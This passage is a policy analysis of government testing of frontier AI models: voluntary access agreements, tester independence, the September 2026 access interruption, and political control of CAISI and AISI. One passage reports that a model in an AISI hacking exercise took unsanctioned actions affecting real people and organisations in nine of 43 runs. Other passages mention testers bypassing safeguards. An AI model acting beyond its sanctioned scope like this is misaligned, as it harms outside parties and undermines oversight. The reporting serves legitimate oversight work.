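Licensed private auditors could eventually provide more capacity than any of these options, which is why several American bills rely on them. Khan doubts they are needed yet. The federal scheme for checking cloud-computing services uses private assessors because the volume is too high for government to manage, whereas about five laboratories build frontier models. A single public team could manage 100 or even 200 examinations a year if Congress funded it. Private auditors would have to recruit from the same small pool of qualified people, and the government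 would still need staff to license them.

The balance would change if developers released many more versions or the law covered every model they use internally. ARI's plan to bring in private verifiers gradually, one risk domain at a time, allows for that. But the government would still have to check the verifiers' work. Repeating one examination in five would take about six examiners in the lower case and 17 in the higher one. These examiners would have to be at least as good as the verifiers, so using private verifiers would reduce the number of people the government must find without making them easier to recruit.

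AI agents could reduce the work itself. OpenAI's blueprint suggests using AI to help carry out assessments, and agents can already run many routine tests. The slow part is often interpreting the results. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem, guessed the answer or failed because the question was faulty. A regulator that used an agent for this reading would probably be relying on a product of one of the companies it examines. It could have a second company's model check the results and have people recheck a random sample. This would save some of the 12 or 18 person-weeks, but not most of them until the checks had proved reliable.

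## Voluntary access to models and the independence of the tester

A testing body can test only the models it can access, however well staffed it is. CAISI and AISI both rely on voluntary access, which developers grant by agreement and can withdraw.

### What the agreements provide

CAISI has agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

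NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI test models before and after release. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can measure what a model would do for someone who got past them. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which is useful for weapons risks because a realistic test question may itself be secret. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* similarly argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security.

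AISI tests the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in 2025, listed what testers need to do this well. They need the version of the model that the public will use and a "helpful only" version, which developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests. They also need to switch other safeguards on and off, train the model further, and talk regularly with the developer's own evaluators. Developers had no duty to meet these needs, but AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reported in 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI had shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

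To keep its work confidential, AISI limits each project to named staff and gives code names to the main companies and to each pre-release test. It also wants developers to guarantee not to log its tests, since a developer that saw the questions could tune its filters to them.

AISI planned three levels of testing. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report. If the results are worrying, specialists spend another one to two weeks on manual work, and the most serious cases go to expert teams for several more weeks. If the last level took three weeks, testing a model at all three levels would take five to seven weeks.

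The American plan allows less time. Under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, developers would voluntarily share models 30 days before a wider release. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said later that month that there was no process for this yet. In August the administration met technology leaders to finalise a review that would cover only closed models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the White House would ever release the details.

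CAISI's announcement leaves out several terms that affect CAISI's independence: how long before release a developer must hand over a model, whether the developer may keep some models back or ask for changes to a report, and how either side can end the agreement. AISI's accounts of its own work omit the same terms. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a late or missing model breaks an agreement.

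### Four ways dependence could bias a tester

A developer can choose what the institute tests. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to AISI, though probably because of pressure from Washington. A developer can also supply a version that differs from the final product. Charlie Maynard's complaint about GPT-5.5 illustrates this risk.

Developers may hold back models because they expect bad results. This is only an inference, but the effect could be large. Suppose developers build ten models, three of which have a serious weakness, and the institute finds the weakness in every weak model it tests. If it tests all ten, it will report a problem in 30% of them. If developers hold back two of the three weak models, it will test eight and report a problem in 12.5%, even though it did every test properly.

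A developer can also limit the time or depth of a test. Maynard complained that AISI had too little time with two Anthropic models, and AISI has written that evaluators often face time pressure when a release is imminent. To save time, it designs its tests and drafts the form of its reports before the model arrives. Ordinary commercial hurry could explain the time pressure, so it doesn't show that any company cut a test short to hide something. But a short test favours the developer whatever the motive, because testers who run out of time are likely to miss weaknesses. The problem grows as safeguards improve, because a testing period that was long enough for one generation may be too short for the next.

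The depth of a tester's access matters just as much. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and often the ability to train it further. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the training data. A tester with black-box access can show that a filter failed but may misjudge why, and so recommend the wrong fix.

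A third danger is that the developer influences what the public reads. Some of AISI's findings appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. The developer controls the text of these cards, so readers cannot tell what the institute wanted included. These documents can't show whether developers have also persuaded an institute to soften its own reports. The developer has one good reason to see a report early, because publishing a working attack before the company has fixed the weakness would help criminals. That justifies a short delay or the removal of some technical details, but not a change to the conclusion. AISI could publish its test plans afterwards so that readers could check whether any planned results were missing.

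Finally, a developer could withdraw access from a body whose rules it dislikes. AISI lost access in September, but the evidence points to an American government request rather than retaliation by a company, and AISI had no rules to retaliate against. The fear of losing access has already affected British policy, though. Narayan gave it in July as a reason for caution about legislation, an argument that did not require any developer to make a threat. It is much harder to know whether the same fear has made AISI's advice milder.

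Developers have reasons not to cut off an institute's access carelessly. They get free testing from some of the best specialists in the field, and excluding a respected institute would attract suspicion. Those reasons are probably weaker when the institute finds a weakness that should delay a release than when it finds one the company can quietly repair.

### The September 2026 episode

On 1 September, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale and released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved organisations. According to AWS (2026), Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model with its full cyber and biology capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was not among the approved organisations, and Jones (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic had released without submitting it to the institute.

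AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but it could not examine Mythos 5.1, the version that would show most clearly what the model could do for an attacker. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office replied only that AISI still worked closely with the industry, "including Anthropic".

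OpenAI was still cooperating at that point. Jones reports that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model in the same week, although the company rated the model's cyber capability "critical".

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

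Neither company explained itself. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to *Politico*, which reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the September launches as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The evidence for Mythos 5.1 comes from Anthropic's own statement about who could use it and from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, who acknowledged that the institute lacked access. The evidence that OpenAI kept Sol and Luna from AISI is weaker because it rests on the reported request.

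The date of the White House's first request is also unclear. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the request prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but the company restricted it more than three weeks before anyone reported a request. The White House may have made an earlier request in private, as the official's reference to a standing policy suggests. AISI's test of Astra fits that account only if American agencies had already finished with the model or had made an exception. Anthropic also had reason to be careful without being asked, because in June the government had imposed export restrictions on the previous generation of the same models.

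On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher adds that the change also covered Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Narayan.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gives the length of the interruption as 17 days. That matches the time between the two newspaper reports, but the real gap may have been different. If AISI got Mythos 5.1 only after the reversal, it waited about 40 days after the model's release. AISI has since published results from a version of Mythos 5.2 that it tested before release, so access resumed for at least one later model.

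The episode shows that voluntary access can depend on the developer's government as well as the developer. AISI may have been on excellent terms with Anthropic and still lost access to the model. A formal partnership between governments did not prevent this either. In 2024, AISI announced that it had signed an agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them.

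The pressure also worked without a published legal order. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Informal requests are hard to challenge in court, and a company that has just been through an export ban is unlikely to ignore them. The FRONTIER Act might not help, because its limits on informal pressure concern imminent catastrophic risk, and the White House gave a different reason in September.

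That reason had some merit. If a new model can find holes in government networks, a country will want to fix its own before it shares the model, even with an ally. But testing in sequence leaves the second tester less time before release. If American agencies took all of the planned 30 days, AISI would start on the day the public got the model. The two institutes could avoid this by testing at the same time, with AISI promising to report weaknesses in American systems to Washington first.

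Regaining access through lobbying may also have weakened AISI's independence, by giving it a reason to avoid findings that embarrass the White House as well as those that embarrass developers. This is an inference, and AISI has continued to publish critical work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should do more work that doesn't need early access, such as supporting private British testing firms and research into verifying AI systems. This would make AISI less vulnerable, but it would not help anyone outside the United States find a dangerous weakness before release.

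### What cooperation achieves

Voluntary access has produced results much faster than law has. AISI assessed 30 models in its first two years, according to Hurel and colleagues, and CAISI completed its 40 evaluations without any statute. The European Commission has not yet reported any evaluations. The comparison is a little unfair because the Commission's powers are so new, but Europe also spent years passing the law that created them.

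Cooperation also gives testers information they might not know to ask for. Suppose a company's biological filter checks text but not images. An engineer who trusts AISI may mention this in the first meeting, so the testers can spend their two weeks measuring how serious the gap is. Otherwise, they might spend the two weeks on text and never find it.

Developers publish some findings that reflect badly on them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, for example, list vulnerabilities that AISI found. This is good evidence that voluntary testing can find real problems and that companies will admit to some of them. It is weaker evidence of how companies handle findings they dispute or can't fix in time, which are the ones a regulator would most need to see.

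AISI's tests in July provide a more serious example. The institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. These runs were part of a set of 122, some of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting harm, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

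AISI published an incident report on 4 August. On 23 October Anthropic published a long analysis alongside an independent one from AISI. Neither side was faultless, since AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, but both explained what had gone wrong. Anthropic's openness is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because AISI had already made the incident public. But the detailed investigation would have been much harder without Anthropic's help, and the fact that AISI published first suggests that depending on the company had not silenced it.

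### Why a legal right may yield less

The AI Office already has a right of access, backed by fines. Of the American proposals, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would provide the most extensive access to a company. The FRONTIER Act would give access mainly to private verifiers that the developer chooses, and the test in OpenAI's blueprint would stop being compulsory once CAISI's deadline passed. In Britain, a right of access has only been proposed.

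A legal right of access works best for things that a law can list. It can cover a model's weights, source code or API access, but a company could supply all of these and volunteer nothing else. If the company provided only the public version, the regulator would learn how well the safeguards worked but much less about what the model could do without them. A version without refusal training might not exist unless the developer made one.

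Current European commitments leave plenty of room for such disputes. Signatories to the EU code promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components and versions without safeguards where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as sufficient. This promise applies to outside evaluators, so it does not define what the AI Office itself may demand.

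Companies will often have a legitimate reason to offer less access, because deep access creates security risks. Hurel and colleagues list seven, including theft of the model, tampering and accidental exposure. Google funded their research, but the concern is real, since a foreign spy could steal a copy of the weights from a badly protected government office. Companies can also use this concern as an excuse, which a regulator can weaken by testing on the developer's own premises or in a secure facility that both sides have inspected.

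The threat of fines would also make companies more guarded. An engineer who would have mentioned a filter's problem with images may answer only the regulator's question, and a dispute about one document could last longer than the model's time on the market.

A legal right to access is still useful. Under the voluntary system, a company that refuses to provide a model faces no legal penalty, and the institute can only complain. A legal right would allow refusal to be penalized. It may also improve cooperation, because a developer has less to gain by holding out if it knows the regulator can insist. It would be sensible to put the minimum into law and leave the rest to cooperation. The law would require developers to provide both versions of the model a fixed number of weeks before release, let testers switch safeguards off and train the model further, and not log the tests. A developer that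 refused could not release the model until it complied.

Such a law still could not guarantee access against the wishes of another government. If the US government ordered OpenAI to keep a model from the AI Office, the Commission could fine the company or keep the model off the European market, but could not obtain the model itself. These penalties would give the Commission considerable leverage over a model on sale in Europe, but very little over one that a company uses only in its own American offices.

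### A test of independence

Anyone judging a testing body can ask five questions:

1. **Who chooses the model?** The tester should be able to name any model it wants, including one that the developer uses only internally.
2. **Who sets the access level?** The tester should decide whether it needs safeguards removed, further training or access to the weights.
3. **Who sets the timing?** The tester should have a guaranteed period before release, with more time if the first results are worrying.
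4. **Who controls the published text?** The developer may correct errors and ask for a delay on security grounds, but the tester should have the last word.
5. **What happens after a refusal?** There should be a consequence that the developer would rather avoid, such as a delayed release.

| Question | AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer, and in September the White House | The developer, under agreements with undisclosed terms | The Office, if the legal conditions for an evaluation are met |
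| Access level | Negotiated, and sometimes with safeguards off | Negotiated, and often with safeguards reduced or removed | The Office can demand API access and source code, but has yet to report doing so |
| Timing | Mostly the developer's release date | Mostly the developer's release date, with a planned 30 days | The Office, but with no specific right to test before release |
| Published text | AISI for its own reports, the developer for system cards | The administration, which stopped publication in June | The Commission, with no evaluation published so far |
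| Refusal | No legal penalty | No legal penalty, though the White House can apply pressure | A fine, and possibly limits on sale |

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers but AISI has a much stronger record, so judging a tester's access and independence takes evidence of what happens in practice as well as a review of its powers. For each test, a body could publish the dates it requested and received the model, the version it received, the hours it spent and any changes the developer requested to the report. It could also list the models it requested but did not get, after a delay if a name would reveal an unreleased product. AISI could start doing this without a new law, but developers would have to agree to it while access remains voluntary.

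## Political control of the standard-setter

A public body can be independent of developers and still answer to the government of the day, which appoints its head and may decide whether it publishes its reports. In 2026, for example, the White House intervened in CAISI's leadership and publications, and the administration restricted individual models on grounds that outsiders could not check.

### CAISI's year

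In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him after four days, according to Transformer. MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the White House did so once it realised he had worked for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* gives much the same reason, citing *The Hill*. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

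The department's account is milder. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but said the department had decided to go in another direction. The department appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. None of these accounts mentions a fault in Burns's work.

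CAISI announced its three newest testing agreements on 5 May. Rozen (2026) checked the link for *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* and found that the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that CAISI's staff had to take the page down without being given a reason. The agreements seem to have survived, since CAISI continued testing.

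The deletion came during a dispute over who should test frontier models. The Office of the National Cyber Director wanted a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials replied that companies would end their voluntary cooperation if intelligence agencies ran the tests. A third group of aides opposed almost any regulation. On 21 May Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order whose draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate.

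*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order the president signed on 2 June, gave the most sensitive work to agencies outside the Commerce Department. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities and decide which models it covers, and they need only consult Commerce.

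A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. In a reply quoted in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the White House said that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda. It neither confirmed nor denied the pause. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI's public reports had exposed security weaknesses in Chinese models. In November CAISI was still not publishing, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

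Fall resigned in July after three months. Commerce said his appointment had always been temporary and that it expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 20 July. By November it had not named one, and the director of NIST was still doing both jobs. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, under Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios. Cairncross left the government on 19 November.

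Some of these events are better supported than others. Reuters itself checked that the page was missing, and Commerce confirmed the changes of director. The only sources for the order to stop publishing and the new reporting lines are unnamed officials, but no new reports have appeared, which makes the order hard to doubt.

### The Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 decisions

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

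Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. The government also believed that someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic answered that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find too.

CAISI seems to have had little influence on the outcome. Transformer reports that CAISI tested the model days before the shutdown and that Fall received a briefing, but that presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) also describes a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over the response.

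Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, gave Congress a different impression. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the part of Commerce that does such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. Both accounts could be true, because officials can read a test result and then decide on other grounds. But CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments, and the government had not released the order either, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* pointed out at the time.

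On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, but kept the right to change the list "at any time". He wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place, though Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) found it unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models about two and a half weeks after imposing them.

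CAISI did more in the case of GPT-5.6. Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), but CAISI ran the additional tests before the general launch on 9 July. The claim about the tests comes from a single unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July. If it is true, Transformer's account, which roughly describes CAISI as peripheral, understates its technical work but accurately reflects its lack of authority.

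A White House official denied that the administration had cleared the launch, saying "No such permission is required or granted." The June order rules out mandatory licensing, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's voluntary process. Developers therefore have good reason to follow the process even though it is voluntary.

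### Discretion and a published requirement

It is hard to tell what standard Fable 5 failed. AISI has found a way round the safeguards of every system it has tested, so the standard can't have required safeguards that nobody can get round. Anthropic's models were back on sale within weeks, so it can't have been a simple ban on models with Mythos-level hacking ability either. The company may have improved its safeguards in the meantime, but nobody has said how good they had to be.

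The choice of customers was just as opaque. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent the government customers' names and received feedback. TechSpot, in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, could not establish what made a customer eligible. A company that the government left off the list had no criteria to meet and no way to appeal.

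The government also treated the two developers differently. It sent OpenAI a request before its launch, but sent Anthropic an order after its launch, with a threat of criminal penalties. The timing may explain the difference, since Fable 5 was already on sale when the government learned of the weakness. But the administration was also in open conflict with Anthropic, and the public record does not show whether the timing or the conflict was the reason. Even an official who acted fairly would have had difficulty proving that politics played no part.

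With a published requirement, outsiders could have compared both companies' test results against the same limit. Under a cyber rule like the biological one sketched earlier, Anthropic would have known on 12 June what it had to repair and by when.

Discretion lets officials act quickly, as Lutnick did three days after the release, and they will need some of it for dangers that no rule foresaw. They can still turn a first emergency decision into a rule for the next case. The law firm Mayer Brown suggests in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Commerce could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a general control, so that every developer knows at what point the government becomes concerned.

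### AISI after its department

In 2026 the British government abolished AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A prime minister can close a department without an act of Parliament, and AISI has no statute of its own, so its survival depended on a political decision.

AISI survived with few visible changes. By September the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, was answering questions about AISI's access to models. The institute kept publishing, and its directors could warn the prime minister in a public letter. AISI fared much better than CAISI, although British law did little to ensure this.

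AISI's influence comes partly from personal connections. Transformer notes that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director in 2025. These connections help AISI's findings reach people who can act on them. They could also make it awkward to publish a finding that embarrasses the prime minister, though there is no sign that this has happened. A less friendly government could silence AISI as easily as the White House silenced CAISI.

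### A statute and a protected head

The AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a basis in statute, and the added stability might help it recruit. But unless the bill explicitly assigned CAISI the testing of frontier models, a president could again give that important work to other agencies. An explicit assignment would also be rigid, because Congress would have to amend the law whenever the work changed.

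The bill also orders a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, and some lawmakers have considered placing it in the Energy, State or War Department. A move would put CAISI under a different cabinet member and might change its resources, but it would not make CAISI more independent.

Senate confirmation alone offers little protection against a removal like that of Burns, though a confirmed head with a fixed term seems the obvious remedy. Cairncross held a confirmed post, and although accounts of his departure differ, one White House official said the administration had let him go, according to Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026). In 2025 Trump dismissed Susan Monarez, the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, within a month of her confirmation, after a clash over vaccine policy described in the Washington Examiner's *Trump CDC director ousted less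 than a month after taking office*.

A fixed term therefore needs a limit on dismissal. Under EU data-protection law, members of the national authorities serve for at least four years, and a government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. American presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so in the United States a fixed term would mainly make a dismissal more politically damaging. Protection also weakens accountability, because a new government may be stuck with an incompetent regulator for years. Because confirmation is slow, a law should name a senior career official to take over during a vacancy, so that the government cannot gain control by leaving the post empty.

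### Published reasons and court review

**A duty to publish results and reasons** would address the halt to CAISI's reports most directly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets American vehicle-safety standards, analyses its crash tests and shares the data with the public. But a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals far more than crash-test data does.

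Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want the levels fixed from the start, because officials tend to classify more when the limits aren't set in advance. The law could also set a deadline for disclosure, such as 30 days after a model's release, and require the standard-setter to announce when it is withholding a result. In an emergency, it could issue an order first and give its reasons a few days later, so that the duty to explain need not delay the order. Meeting these requirements would still take up testers' time, and a public rating might make a model look safer than the classified findings warrant.

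**Court review** gives those reasons some force because a judge can test them. ARI would require the government to go to court within 72 hours of an emergency order. Existing law provides much less review. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies, so a challenger has to show a more basic fault, such as that the government exceeded its powers.

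Mayer Brown sees weaknesses in Lutnick's order on that point. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring such access under the law. The order also relied on rules about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict foreigners everywhere.

The company that sued over the order was a customer with employees in Canada. Anthropic publicly disputed the order but negotiated with the government, whose goodwill it would also need for its next release. A law on release decisions should therefore let both developers and affected customers sue.

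Review can take longer than a model's time on the market, and ordinary judges may defer to the government on technical or secret evidence. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals against some of Ofcom's decisions, reduces the problem with technical evidence by seating specialists beside a legally qualified chair. A tribunal for frontier AI would also need members with security clearance, who would be scarce.

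### Protected money and rules on staff

The government can weaken CAISI through its annual budget without openly disputing its findings. A statutory levy on developers could provide funding that neither developers nor ministers can cut at will. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority funds its work through fees from the firms it regulates.

Nguyen and colleagues would go further, letting industry pay for shared testing tools but allowing only funding from neutral sources to pay for writing the safety specifications. They also want developers to promise several years of funding and model access in the same agreement, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. They draw a comparison with credit-rating agencies, which, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the companies they rated.

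Secure funding does not help if the head of the body refuses it. Congress let the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its budget from the Federal Reserve, outside the annual spending bills. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head, a Trump appointee, declined to draw the next instalment, and Congress later cut the maximum it could draw by almost half. A funding law should make the transfer automatic, although legislators would then lose one of their best means of correcting a regulator that performs badly.

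**Rules for staff who move to or from developers** would protect the body from both companies and politicians. Burns's time at Anthropic was a reasonable concern, but without a stated rule, nobody can tell a precaution against a conflict of interest from a reprisal against his former employer. Federal ethics rules already require officials to stay out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless they get permission. Under that rule, Burns could have led CAISI while a deputy handled Anthropic's models.

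Moves in the other direction also need rules. American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave. The same ban would suit people who test frontier models, and Nguyen and colleagues want conflict rules that make evaluation a career rather than a route to a job at a developer. But only a few companies build these models, so staff would have to recuse themselves from the most important cases, and some good candidates would refuse a job that limited where they could work next. Paying people during the waiting period would help, at the taxpayer's expense.

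### The case for political control

Many people think elected leaders should decide which safeguards to require. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

A better argument for political control doesn't depend on who is president. Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown weaknesses across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web. Whether to release such a model is partly a question of national defence, and the answer may depend on intelligence that a technical body does not have. Voters can remove a president who makes the wrong decision, but they can't remove a regulator. Some people also told the Associated Press that moving CAISI closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

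This is a good case for letting elected politicians decide how much risk the country should accept, but a poor one for letting them hide or alter test results, because voters cannot judge a decision without knowing what the government knew. Some politicians who accept strong executive power also want it to follow a procedure. Josh Hawley, for example, welcomed the administration's informal testing but wanted "a little more process around it".

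British monetary policy offers a way to combine the two. The Bank of England sets interest rates, but in extreme circumstances the Treasury can overrule it through an order that lapses unless Parliament approves it. For frontier AI, the regulator would publish its findings, and a minister could override a particular decision with the same kind of public order. Lutnick could still have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June, but he would have had to disclose any disagreement with CAISI's assessment. The details of the weakness could have stayed secret while Anthropic fixed it.
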